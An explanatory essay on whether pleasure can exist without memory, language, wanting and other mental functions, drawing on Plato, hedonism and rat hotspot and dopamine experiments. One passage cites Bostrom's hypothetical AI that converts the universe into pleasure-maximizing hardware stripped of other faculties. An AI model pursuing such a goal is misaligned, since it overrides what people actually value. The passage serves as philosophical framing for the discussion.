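# Which Mental Functions Can Pleasure Exist Without? Evidence from Neuroscience

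## What would it mean for pleasure to exist without other mental functions?

Pleasure normally occurs alongside other mental functions. A person who enjoys a meal usually also wants more of it, can say that it is good, remembers it the next day and may plan to have it again. Brain damage, drugs and surgery can disrupt some of these functions and spare others. Some patients can no longer form lasting memories, some have lost language, and some animals live without a cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain's hemispheres. In many such cases, researchers have seen pleasure, or behavior that looks like it, continue. How much these cases prove is a question for both neuroscience and philosophy, because it depends on what pleasure is and what a mind needs in order to feel it.

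Philosophers asked this question long before anyone could test it. In Plato's *Philebus* (fourth century BC; translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, because "If I have enjoyment, I have everything." Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without mind, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Without memory, Protarchus could not recall ever having enjoyed anything, and no recollection of a present pleasure would stay with him. Without true opinion, he could not think that he was enjoying himself when he was. Without the power of calculation, he could not work out that he would enjoy himself in the future. Socrates says such a life belongs to a mollusc or an oyster, which leaves Protarchus speechless. Protarchus goes on to reject a life of intellect without pleasure as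 well, and chooses a mixture of the two.

Socrates is testing whether pleasure is the good, which he has already said must be sufficient by itself and chosen by every creature able to live by it. His argument therefore shows at most that nobody would choose the oyster's life. The oyster might still have pleasures, though scholars dispute whether Plato thought so. *The Jellyfish's Pleasures* (O'Reilly, 2019) argues that he did not, or not in any sense that matters. On O'Reilly's reading, the animal is more likely a jellyfish, which Plato chose because ancient writers doubted that it could sense anything. Its body undergoes the restoration that would please another creature, but the change never registers with the animal as a whole, so the animal cannot enjoy it. The line about true opinion is a difficulty for this reading, because the Greek seems to grant that the enjoyment goes on unnoticed.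 She prefers to translate it as "even if you were enjoying".

O'Reilly also reads each loss as causing the next. Without memory, Protarchus loses his beliefs about his present pleasure, and without those beliefs he can't plan for future pleasures. This is partly an empirical claim. Someone who forgets everything within minutes but can still say, while tasting chocolate, that it is good would cast doubt on the first step. Such a person wouldn't disprove it, because Plato's "memory" includes holding on to a pleasure from one moment to the next, which they may still be able to do. Neuroscientists can now study memory, judgment about one's own present state, and planning separately.

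The modern version of the question is about building a mind. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware optimized to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in his book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that fills the universe with hedonium and, to save resources, leaves out every faculty that pleasure doesn't need. His examples were memory, sensory perception, executive function (the planning and control of action) and language. This list overlaps heavily with Socrates's. The scenario assumes that something pleasant would remain, which O'Reilly's Plato denies. Even if pleasure could survive the loss of any single faculty, it might not survive the loss of all of them at once.

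The usual reason for wanting pleasure to exist without other mental functions is hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, hedonism's best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. If he was right, memory and language are good for someone only as means to pleasure or protection from suffering, and a mind that had the same pleasure without them would have lost nothing of value.

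In a thought experiment descended from Plato's oyster, a soul waiting in heaven can choose either a fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of a barely sentient oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. On Bentham's hedonist view, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. If a human year contains a thousand times the pleasure of an oyster year, an oyster life of 80,000 years contains as much pleasure as the human life. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted, though some would choose the oyster's. Hedonism is a minority position; according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone who writes about welfare discusses it but few endorse it. It is an assumption that no experiment on pleasure can establish, and the ethical interest of a mind with pleasure but few other functions depends heavily on it.

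### Felt pleasure, 'liking' and 'wanting'

Hedonists care about felt pleasure, meaning pleasure as a conscious experience that there is something it is like to have. Nobody can measure it directly. In adults, the best evidence is usually what they say they feel, but animals, infants and many patients cannot report their feelings.

Neuroscientists therefore measure reactions. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) uses 'liking', in quotation marks, to mean a measurable positive reaction to a reward, whether or not any feeling accompanies it. On their first day of life, human infants relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and make a disgusted face when they taste something bitter. Rats rhythmically stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. In the taste reactivity test,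 experimenters put substances with different tastes into an animal's mouth and score these movements.

'Wanting' is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it. Researchers measure it by how readily an animal approaches and how hard it works. It differs from a considered wish, since a smoker who has decided to quit may still feel drawn to an open packet. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes how compulsive 'wanting' can last for months or years in people with addictions.

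Berridge and Kringelbach cite experiments in which healthy people showed 'liking' reactions and changed their behavior in response to images or other stimuli too brief or too mild to notice, yet felt no pleasure. People's reports of their feelings are also imperfect evidence, because two people may rate the same stimulus differently if one has a wider range of past experience, such as childbirth or a severe injury, to compare it with. Berridge and Kringelbach think 'liking' reactions probably evolved first and conscious pleasure came later, in some species, with more elaborate brain circuits. If so, an animal could lick its lips at sugar and feel nothing, and the hardest question about animals and patients who cannot speak would be whether they feel pleasure when they show 'liking' reactions.

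Some philosophers define pleasure in a way that would settle part of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* contrasts phenomenal accounts, which define pleasure by how a state feels, with attitudinal accounts, on which pleasure involves an attitude of the subject. On Chris Heathwood's attitudinal account, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that someone has while believing that she has it and desiring to have it. Pleasure then requires both belief and desire, so no patient could be a counterexample. A rat without 'wanting' would not be one either, since it might make no effort to get sugar and still desire, in Heathwood's sense, the taste already in its mouth. The notion of felt pleasure comes from phenomenal accounts. It doesn't specify which other functions pleasure needs, so experiments can investigate that question.

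### The cortex and what lies beneath it

The cortex supports language, planning and detailed perception. A few of its regions matter especially for pleasure: the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes; the insula, folded into the side of each hemisphere; and the anterior cingulate cortex, where the two hemispheres face each other. Brain-imaging studies often find activity in these regions when people enjoy something.

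The subcortical structures lie beneath the cortex. One of them, the nucleus accumbens, is deep in the front half of the brain. It sends much of its output to the ventral pallidum, which sits at the base of the forebrain in front of the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus helps regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature. The amygdala, also subcortical, responds to threats and rewards.

The brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and keeps breathing and swallowing going. It also contains the basic circuitry for lip-licking and gaping. Berridge and Kringelbach stress that these expressions are more than brainstem reflexes, because the forebrain (the cortex and the subcortical structures above the brainstem) strongly controls them. For instance, hunger and fullness change the reaction to the same taste.

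Because of this layering, it matters where an experimenter cuts. A decorticate animal has lost its cortex but keeps the accumbens, the pallidum and the hypothalamus. A decerebrate animal's brainstem is cut off from everything above it. Both animals may lick their lips at sugar, but the accumbens or the pallidum could contribute to that response only in the decorticate animal.

### What a dissociation shows

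A dissociation is a case in which one function is lost or changed while another is preserved. In a hypothetical example, an infection has destroyed much of the brain tissue that a patient named Ruth needs to form new memories. When she eats a piece of chocolate, she smiles, calls it delicious and rates it as highly as healthy people do, but ten minutes later she has no idea that she ate it. This is a single dissociation because her pleasure is preserved despite her memory loss.

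A skeptic can reply that remembering is harder than enjoying. If both depend on the same resource, and remembering needs more of it, moderate damage will impair memory first. The standard answer is to look for someone with the reverse pattern, such as a man with severe anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure) who recalls every meal in detail but enjoys none of them. He and Ruth would together form a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that neuropsychologists infer from such a pair that the two functions are relatively independent.

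The pair rules out the skeptic's explanation. Suppose that a single quantity *p*, such as general brain health, determines both a person's memory score *M* and pleasure score *L*, and that neither score ever falls when *p* rises. Ruth's *M* is lower than the man's, so her *p* must be lower than his. But her *L* is higher, so her *p* must also be higher. This is a contradiction, so no such quantity determines both scores. Schmidt and Biafora proved this in general form, and *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reproduces their proof.

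A double dissociation between memory and pleasure does not prove that pleasure can exist without memory. Suppose that pleasure needs a small amount of memory and a working ventral pallidum. Ruth has kept that small amount of memory, and the man has lost his pallidum. Their cases form a perfect double dissociation, yet a person with no memory at all would feel no pleasure. For the claim that pleasure can exist without memory, the completeness of Ruth's memory loss therefore matters more than the man's case. If she had lost all her memory and could still feel pleasure, her case alone would be enough. A double dissociation also does not show that the brain has a separate part for each function. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work on artificial neural networks in which damage produced double dissociations although the networks had no such parts.

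### Four ways in which pleasure could depend on a function

"Pleasure needs language" could mean several things, and a single patient seldom bears on all of them.

The capacity for pleasure might need language to develop. A child might have to learn to speak, or at least to grasp concepts, before anything could feel good to her, but she might keep that capacity even if she later lost language. So an adult who still enjoys music after losing language in a stroke is not evidence against this possibility. Testing it requires studying creatures that never had language.

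A mental function might be necessary to trigger certain pleasures. For example, enjoying a pun requires understanding the words, and looking forward to a holiday requires some idea of the future. Losing such a function would remove the pleasures that depend on it but leave others, such as the pleasure of tasting sugar. Much human pleasure depends on memory and language in this way, which is perhaps why it seems natural to think that all of it does.

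A mental function might be necessary for pleasure to be felt at all. O'Reilly reads Plato as holding that belief is necessary in this way. On this reading, the jellyfish has everything that would normally cause enjoyment but enjoys nothing, because it can't register any of it as its own. Of the four kinds of dependence, only this one might limit how much could be removed from a mind built for pleasure.

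A mental function might be needed only to report pleasure. A patient who has lost language, for example, may enjoy her breakfast as much as anyone but be unable to say so. Losing a function needed to feel pleasure can look the same as losing one needed to report it, because in both cases the patient may lick her lips but not tell us she feels pleasure.

### How a dissociation can mislead

Brain damage rarely removes a function cleanly. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibers that connects language areas. Across the group, picture naming and word repetition tended to fail together, with a correlation of 0.73, which is hard to explain if each has a route entirely to itself. Two of the patients seem to show a double dissociation, since one named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated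 only 60% of words, while the other named 28% of pictures and repeated every word. However, the first patient had damage to only 31% of the bundle. Partial damage is also a concern in Ruth's case, because if a tenth of the damaged tissue still works, that tenth may be all that her pleasure requires.

The brain may also have changed since the damage. Reasoning from patients assumes subtraction, meaning that an injured brain works like a healthy one minus the missing piece. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* found support for subtraction in JB, a patient with a selective loss of verbal short-term memory, but only in that domain. Compensation after an injury can improve one function at the expense of another, and *Systemic neuropsychology* lists this among the possible sources of double dissociations. If healthy tissue in Ruth's brain has taken over some of the work of memory,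 she still has some memory, and her case doesn't show that pleasure can exist without it. If her brain has developed a way to produce pleasure that bypasses memory, she is still an example of pleasure without memory, but a poor guide to how pleasure works in other people. The brain has the most room to reorganize in these ways when the damage occurs before birth.

An easy test hides mild deficits because nearly everyone gets full marks. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* predicts this "ceiling effect" in healthy people on tasks such as repeating words or naming the next month. Asking Ruth whether chocolate is nice has the same problem, since she could have lost half of her pleasure and still say yes. For tasks with a wider spread of scores, the paper uses a stricter rule, which counts a dissociation only if the gap between a patient's two scores is larger than healthy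 people's scores would predict. It also separates "classical" dissociations, in which only one score is below normal, from "strong" ones, in which both are below normal and one is much worse. A strong dissociation in Ruth would be weaker evidence that her pleasure never needed memory, because her pleasure would have suffered too.

Tests of the lost function can also fail by missing what remains of it. If Ruth cannot recall the chocolate but reaches for the same box the next morning, some memory of it has survived.

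## Where in the brain is pleasure produced?

To judge whether an injury has spared someone's pleasure, researchers need some idea of which parts of the brain produce it. Brain imaging can't show this on its own because, as Berridge and Kringelbach stress, imaging studies are correlational. When someone eats chocolate in a scanner, some of the active regions may be producing the pleasure while others store a memory of the taste or help decide whether to have more. To find out whether a region causes pleasure, an experimenter has to change its activity and see whether the pleasure changes too. That is rarely possible in people, so most of the evidence comes from rats, and it concerns 'liking', the measurable reaction, rather than felt pleasure.

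Experimenters have found several small regions in the rat brain where stimulation roughly doubles 'liking' reactions to sugar. Damage to most of these regions leaves normal 'liking' intact. The known exception is the back half of the ventral pallidum, where damage makes rats gape at sugar as if it were bitter.

### The taste reactivity test

Nearly all of this evidence depends on the taste reactivity test. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) traces the test to the early 1970s, when Steiner described the faces newborns make at different tastes. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted it for rats.

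The experimenter first fits the rat with thin plastic tubes that run from the top of its head, through the cheek and into the mouth. Once the rat has recovered from surgery, a pump pushes sugar water, bitter quinine or plain water through one of the tubes, typically a millilitre over one minute. A camera films the rat's mouth from below through a transparent floor, and a scorer later watches the video in slow motion.

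Three movements count as 'liking': sticking the tongue straight out in a steady rhythm, sticking it out to the side, and licking the paws. Gaping, shaking the head, washing the face, flailing the forelimbs and rubbing the chin count as disgust. Some other behaviors, such as letting the solution drip out of the mouth, count as neutral. Since a rat may lick its paws for half a minute but gape for only an instant, scorers count the longer behaviors in blocks of time. Morales (2024), in *Dissociable Mesocorticolimbic Contributions to Pleasure and Motivation*, counted one reaction for every five seconds of paw licking, one for every two seconds of rhythmic tongue movements, and one for each gape.

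Her rats made about 12 'liking' and 3 disgust reactions to a weak sugar solution. A solution about three times as strong raised 'liking' to 17 and left disgust at about 3. Quinine produced 33 disgust reactions and hardly any 'liking'. Plain water fell in between, with about 10 'liking' and 7 disgust reactions. A few licks are therefore weak evidence of pleasure on their own, and the useful measure is how the balance of 'liking' and disgust changes between tastes or conditions.

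Newborn babies, chimpanzees, orangutans, monkeys, rats and mice all react to sweet and bitter tastes with recognizably similar expressions. Berridge and Kringelbach regard these expressions as homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. This is the main reason to think that experiments on a rat's 'liking' might reveal something about human pleasure, though it doesn't show that a rat feels what a person feels.

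Castro and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the test detects more than sweetness, and that licking is not just a reflex triggered by sugar. First, rats can react in the same way to very different tastes. They lick at weak salt water as they do at sugar, and gape at very salty water as they do at quinine. Second, an animal's reaction to the same taste can change. Hunger, for example, increases 'liking' reactions to sugar.

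Salt is a more dramatic example. Rats normally gape at a 3% salt solution, which is about as salty as seawater, but when they are short of sodium, they show 'liking' reactions to it instead. Learning can have the opposite effect. When an experimenter gives a rat a new sweet taste and then injects lithium chloride, which causes nausea, the rat later gapes at that taste. In both cases, the solution stays the same while the rat's bodily needs or experience change, so the reactions depend on some kind of evaluation of the taste.

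The test also separates 'liking' from the motivation to eat, because the pump delivers the taste whether or not the rat would have sought it out. Castro and colleagues describe rats with damage to the central part of the amygdala. When these rats ran short of sodium, they neither sought out salty water nor swallowed more of it when it was pumped into their mouths, yet their reactions to it still shifted from disgust to 'liking'. Measuring only how much they drank would have missed this change.

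### How experimenters find a hotspot

A hedonic hotspot is a small brain region where stimulation increases 'liking' reactions to a pleasant stimulus. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) reports one in the olfactory tubercle, a region on the underside of the forebrain that receives signals about smells and is continuous with the nucleus accumbens. Earlier experiments had shown that rats will work to have addictive drugs delivered into the tubercle's inner front part, which made it a plausible place to look for a hotspot.

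Murata and Berridge implanted guide tubes on both sides of each rat's brain, aimed at either the inner or the outer front part of the tubercle. On separate days, each rat received one of three drugs or the carrier fluid alone:

- DAMGO, which activates mu-opioid receptors, the same receptors that morphine acts on;
- orexin-A, a molecule that the hypothalamus produces and that has a role in hunger and arousal;
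- muscimol, which quiets neurons by activating receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

Each injection was only 0.2 microlitres per side. Twenty-five minutes later, the rats got a weak sugar solution for one minute, and the experimenters compared each rat's reactions with its reactions after an injection of the carrier fluid alone.

In the 13 rats with inner sites, 'liking' reactions rose to 173% of the control level after DAMGO, 183% after orexin and 198% after muscimol. Disgust reactions to the sugar, already rare, fell to 36% of the control level after DAMGO and 49% after orexin. In the 12 rats with outer sites, no drug increased 'liking', and DAMGO reduced it to 61% of the control level. Murata and Berridge suggest that the outer part may be a coldspot, a region where stimulation suppresses 'liking'.

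They also watched the rats between the injection and the sugar, and saw no 'liking' reactions to any of the drugs. So the drugs weren't simply making the rats' tongues move, and stimulating the hotspot wasn't enough to produce 'liking' without a taste. Bostrom's imagined hedonium lacks sensory perception, and these experiments offer no example of 'liking' without it. But they don't show that pleasure requires a sensation, because licking is a reaction to tastes, and a rat could conceivably feel good after an injection without moving its mouth.

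Experimenters also need to know how far a drug has spread, since the needle's position shows only where the drug started. To estimate the spread, they use Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Murata and Berridge injected DAMGO or carrier fluid into the inner tubercle of 12 other rats, removed their brains 85 minutes later and stained slices to show which neurons contained Fos. DAMGO produced a small cloud, or plume, of extra Fos with an average radius of about a quarter of a millimetre. The map of results shows each rat as a dot the size of a plume, colored by how much the rat's 'liking' changed. A hotspot appears as a cluster of dots with large increases.

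The evidence for the inner hotspot is fairly good, because three drugs with different actions all had the same effect there. The outer coldspot is less certain. Murata and Berridge's overall comparison of the four injections at outer sites gave a p-value of 0.21, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about a fifth of the time if none of the injections had an effect. The evidence for a coldspot depends on the single comparison between DAMGO and carrier fluid. They write in their abstract that DAMGO increased disgust at these sites, but their results show no significant change. They tested only one dose of each drug.

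### The map in rats

The accumbens hotspot lies in the upper front quarter of the medial shell, a layer on the inner side of the accumbens. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) puts its volume at about a cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of the accumbens, and reports that DAMGO there doubles or triples 'liking' reactions to sugar. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a research summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that DAMGO in the hotspot also cut negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25%. In the rest of the medial shell, the drug makes rats eat more but doesn't increase 'liking', and toward the back it reduces 'liking', so how much a rat eats is a poor guide to where its brain produces pleasure.

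Other regions have a similar arrangement, with a hotspot in one part and a suppressive area in another.

| Region | Where stimulation increases 'liking' | Where it reduces 'liking' | Part of the cortex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Upper front quarter of the medial shell (about 1 mm³) | Back of the medial shell | No |
| Ventral pallidum | Back half (about 0.8 mm³) | Front half | No |
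| Olfactory tubercle | Inner front part | Perhaps the outer front part | No |
| Parabrachial nucleus | A site in the brainstem | None established | No |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Inner front part (about 8 mm³) | Outer back part | Yes |
| Insula | Far back (about 6 mm³) | Front and middle | Yes |

Two of the six hotspots are in the cortex. The suppressive areas of the orbitofrontal cortex and insula form a continuous strip between these two hotspots. Morales gives the strip's volume as 18 mm³, which is larger than the two hotspots combined. She also found a possible third cortical hotspot in the middle and back of the cingulate cortex, where stimulation nearly doubled 'liking' reactions to sugar.

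The parabrachial nucleus is the only site on the map in the brainstem. Experimenters found it by injecting benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Valium, which increased rats' 'liking' of sweet tastes. Its importance in people is unclear because taste signals pass through it on their way to the forebrain in rats, but may bypass it in primates.

At least some of these sites depend on each other. Berridge and colleagues describe experiments in which DAMGO in either the accumbens or the pallidal hotspot did not increase 'liking' if another drug was blocking opioid receptors in the other hotspot. However, stimulating the accumbens hotspot still made rats eat more when the pallidal receptors were blocked.

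Murata and Berridge looked for signs that the tubercle belongs to the same network. They injected DAMGO into it and compared Fos in 22 regions. With that many comparisons, a few increases are likely to appear by chance, so they corrected for this. Fos had appeared to increase in the pallidal and orbitofrontal hotspots, but neither increase was significant after the correction. The increase in one midbrain region, the front of the ventral tegmental area, was still significant.

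Almost all the hotspot experiments come from Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan. The laboratory has repeated its main finding many times, with different drugs and in different regions, but a weakness in how it scores or interprets the reactions could affect every site on the map. In independent experiments in mice cited by Morales, stimulating the front of the insula produced positive facial reactions and stimulating the back produced disgust. This is the reverse of the pattern in rats and a reason for some caution.

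### Stimulating hotspots with light

Until recently, most of this evidence came from drug injections, so the hotspots might have reflected only how certain drugs act in certain places. Morales and Berridge (2026), in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, tested this possibility with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. The experimenter injects a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel. Neurons that take up the gene build the channel into their membranes, and laser light delivered through an optical fiber then makes them fire.

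Stimulating either cortical hotspot with light doubled the number of 'liking' reactions to sugar, while stimulating the strip between them reduced it. This is good evidence that the hotspots are not just artifacts of opioids or orexin. Morales and Berridge also let rats switch the laser on themselves. The rats did so at sites in the hotspots and at sites in the strip, even though stimulation in the strip made them 'like' sugar less. An animal's willingness to work for brain stimulation is therefore weak evidence that the stimulation is pleasant.

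Morales's dissertation describes in more detail what appears to be an earlier version of these experiments. In 23 rats with fibers in the orbitofrontal hotspot, light raised the average number of 'liking' reactions to weak sugar from 8.8 to 16.5. Pulses at 5 to 40 per second had similar effects. In 13 control rats, which had received a virus without the gene for the channel, light made no difference.

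She also checked whether the laser was merely triggering a mouth movement. If so, one type of movement should have accounted for most of the increase, but rhythmic tongue movements, sideways tongue movements and paw licks all became more frequent. In six rats tested with no solution in the mouth, the laser produced almost no reactions. So here too, the stimulation amplified a response to a taste rather than producing one on its own.

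The results for bitter tastes are harder to interpret. Light in the orbitofrontal hotspot cut disgust reactions to quinine by about 35%, which suggests it made quinine less unpleasant. But it also cut them by 18% in the control rats, whose neurons could not respond to it in the intended way. Morales suggests heat or the light itself may explain part of the effect.

### Is any hotspot necessary?

A region that can increase pleasure may not be needed for it. To find out whether a hotspot is necessary, experimenters have to silence or destroy it. These experiments matter more than the ones in which stimulation increases 'liking' for working out what a mind could lose and still feel pleasure.

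Morales silenced the orbitofrontal hotspot in seven rats, using a different channel that stops neurons from firing when light reaches it. The rats made an average of 14.4 'liking' reactions to sugar without the light and 14.6 with it. Seven rats are too few to rule out a small effect, and the light may not have silenced every neuron in the hotspot. But the result fits older studies in which, according to Morales, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or insula didn't reliably reduce pleasure reactions in rats or people.

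Her explanation is that the cortex is at the top of a hierarchy. It can boost 'liking' by driving the subcortical circuits below it, but those circuits can also produce ordinary 'liking' reactions by themselves. If she is right, the existence of cortical hotspots isn't evidence that pleasure needs a cortex. The cortex might still be necessary for turning 'liking' into felt pleasure, and no experiment that measures rats' facial reactions could rule that out.

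The first clue to the ventral pallidum's role in pleasure came from a 1962 study in which Teitelbaum and Epstein damaged the lateral hypothalamus of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. They also resisted sweetened milk and let it dribble out of their mouths. For years, researchers took this as evidence that the hypothalamus makes food pleasant.

Later experiments undermined that idea. As Castro and colleagues recount, Berridge and Valenstein found that electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat more than four times as much but did not increase their 'liking' reactions to sugar. The 1962 lesions had also been large and extended forward into the ventral pallidum. In 1993 Cromwell and Berridge made smaller lesions with a toxin that kills neurons, and compared damage to the pallidum with damage to neighboring areas. Rats with damage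 to either the hypothalamus or the pallidum stopped eating, but only those with pallidal damage reacted to sugar with disgust.

In 2014 Ho and Berridge narrowed the site to the back half of the pallidum, which also contains the hotspot. Temporarily silencing this area with muscimol caused the same switch to disgust, so the disgust was not just a side effect of dying tissue. Morales later got a similar result by using light to silence neurons. Silencing neurons at the back of the pallidum replaced 'liking' reactions to sugar with disgust, while silencing those at the front made rats eat less but didn't change their reactions to the taste.

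Muscimol quiets neurons in the olfactory tubercle, accumbens and pallidum, but it increases 'liking' in the first two and abolishes it in the pallidum. The wiring between these regions probably explains the difference. Most neurons that project out of the accumbens and tubercle inhibit their targets, and the pallidum is one of the main targets. Quieting these neurons would therefore make the pallidum more active, while muscimol in the pallidum itself would make it less active. Murata and Berridge think their muscimol results fit this account, though they did not test the pathway directly.

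Recordings from individual neurons also implicate the pallidum. Berridge and colleagues measured activity at the back of the pallidum while rats tasted sugar or a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater. The neurons normally fired more for sugar. After the experimenters depleted the rats' sodium, the rats 'liked' the salt as much as the sugar, and the neurons fired equally for both. So their firing tracked how much the rats 'liked' a taste, not whether it was sweet.

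The lesion results still don't prove that pleasure depends on the pallidum. A rat that had only stopped 'liking' sugar should react to it with indifference, but these rats show active disgust. According to Morales, Ho and Berridge explain this by proposing that the pallidum normally restrains circuits elsewhere in the brain that generate disgust, and that damage releases them. If so, it is hard to tell whether the rats have lost their 'liking' of sugar or whether disgust is overriding it. Rats with no connection between the brainstem and the forebrain still lick at sugar, so the pallidum can't be necessary for the licking movements. The lesions do show that an otherwise intact rat needs its pallidum to react to sugar normally. These results concern tastes, and pleasures such as warmth or play might depend less on the pallidum.

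### Evidence from people

In people, both the cortex and subcortical regions respond to pleasant things. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, lists the accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the amygdala and parts of the brainstem among the regions that code how pleasant a reward is. According to Berridge and colleagues, food, sex, cocaine and money activate the ventral pallidum, including the part that corresponds to the rat's hotspot. But nobody has mapped human hotspots by stimulating them one by one. Berridge and Kringelbach extrapolated from rats to mark hotspots on a drawing of the human accumbens and pallidum.

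Imaging studies suggest a larger role for the cortex than the rat experiments do. Berridge and Kringelbach single out a region in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex, toward the front, where activity seems to follow people's reported pleasure more closely than in most other regions. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Rolls (2025) goes further and calls the orbitofrontal cortex the key brain region for emotion in humans and other primates. In *Taste and smell processing in the brain*, he distinguishes it from the taste area at the front of the primate insula, which represents what is in the mouth regardless of hunger, while some orbitofrontal neurons represent how rewarding the food is.

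Both findings could be true even if the orbitofrontal cortex doesn't produce pleasure. If subcortical circuits generated the pleasure and sent a signal to the cortex, orbitofrontal activity would still rise and fall with the pleasure. The cortex could then use that signal to compare foods or choose between them. But primates have a different taste pathway from rats, so a region that rats can do without may do more in people. Patients with orbitofrontal damage provide a better test than imaging.

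In 2006, Miller and colleagues published a case of anhedonia after damage to the pallidum on both sides of the brain, the closest human parallel to the pallidal lesions in rats. The case supports the idea that the pallidum matters for felt pleasure as well as for 'liking', because a person, unlike a rat, can report losing pleasure. But a single case can't establish how often such damage has this effect. Anhedonia is also a common symptom of depression, which an injury can bring on in many ways. The parallel is also inexact, because the rats came to find sweet things disgusting, which is different from losing pleasure.

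If opioids amplify pleasure in people as they do in rats, drugs that activate opioid receptors should make food taste better, and drugs that block the receptors should make it taste worse. Some experiments found such changes in how pleasant people rated what they tasted, while others found weak effects or none.

One reason the effects might be weak is that a drug a person swallows reaches the whole brain, whereas an experimenter can inject a rat's hotspot and leave the neighboring coldspot alone. In rats, opioid stimulation increases 'liking' in some places and reduces it in others, sometimes a millimetre or two apart, so the effects of a swallowed drug could partly cancel out. Weak results in people are therefore compatible with human hotspots like those of the rat, but we would also expect them if opioids contributed little to human pleasure.

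## Can there be pleasure without wanting?

Opioids, orexin and several other chemicals can increase 'liking' in a rat's hotspots. Dopamine never does, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), although journalists often call it the brain's pleasure chemical. Its main role in reward seems to be producing 'wanting'. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve next to a bowl of food, yet they react normally to sugar in the mouth. People with too little dopamine often lose interest in getting things but still rate a milkshake as highly as anyone else does.

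This is good evidence that pleasure can exist without 'wanting'. It is much harder to say whether pleasure can exist without desire of any kind, because some philosophers think a pleasure is just a sensation one wants to be having.

### Why dopamine looked like the pleasure signal

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak current into their own brains. This suggested that the current felt good. Stimulating many of the sites that rats worked hardest for turned out to activate dopamine neurons. These neurons run from the midbrain to the striatum, a large subcortical structure that includes the nucleus accumbens.

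Other findings also seemed to link dopamine to pleasure. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviews experiments in which food, sex and addictive drugs all activated dopamine systems in animals. In people, cocaine and a video game about tanks changed activity in regions that receive dopamine. Drugs that block dopamine receptors made animals work less for rewards, and clumsiness alone could not explain the change. Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and of the cues that predict them. He later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, but by then it had spread widely among scientists and the public.

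This evidence was limited because most of it concerned what animals would do to get a reward. A rat that stops pressing a lever for sugar may no longer enjoy sugar, or may enjoy it as much as ever but no longer want it. The taste reactivity test can distinguish these possibilities because the rat doesn't have to work for the sugar.

Addiction was another reason to doubt that dopamine causes pleasure. Repeated use of drugs such as cocaine can make the dopamine system respond more strongly to them, a change called sensitization that may last for years. Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that if dopamine caused pleasure, sensitized users should enjoy each dose more and be able to get by on less, which isn't what happens in addiction. They propose that sensitization increases 'wanting' but doesn't change pleasure, so people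 can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

### 'Liking' without 'wanting'

Berridge, Venier and Robinson tested the theory that dopamine produces pleasure in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989). They injected rats' midbrains with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating, but their reactions to tastes were essentially unchanged. If dopamine produced pleasure, those reactions should have shifted from 'liking' toward disgust. If it roused animals to respond to things in general, the rats should have reacted less to every taste.

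Berridge and Robinson (1998) reported a more thorough test in rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and the rest of the striatum. These rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve unless they are fed artificially, even when food is within reach. In the first of three experiments, the rats reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine. In the second, they began to gape at a sweet taste after learning to associate it with illness. In the third, the sedative diazepam (Valium), which doesn't act through dopamine, increased their 'liking' reactions as it does in healthy animals.

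The second and third experiments rule out two other explanations of the first. If the rats had been licking by a fixed reflex to sweetness, getting ill would not have made them gape instead. If the test had been so easy that even rats with diminished 'liking' scored normally, diazepam would have had no room to raise their scores. The rats could apparently still gain and lose 'liking' for a taste, even though they never sought one out.

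They still had one or two percent of their dopamine, however. After this kind of damage, surviving neurons can release more dopamine and receptors can become more sensitive to it, so the remaining dopamine might have more effect than its amount suggests. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, avoided this problem by studying mutant mice that cannot make dopamine at all. These mice hardly move or eat, so researchers keep them alive with regular doses of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Once that dopamine was gone, the experimenters counted how often the mice licked from different bottles. The mice still preferred sugar water to plain water. They also preferred saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, though they started bouts of drinking less often than normal mice.

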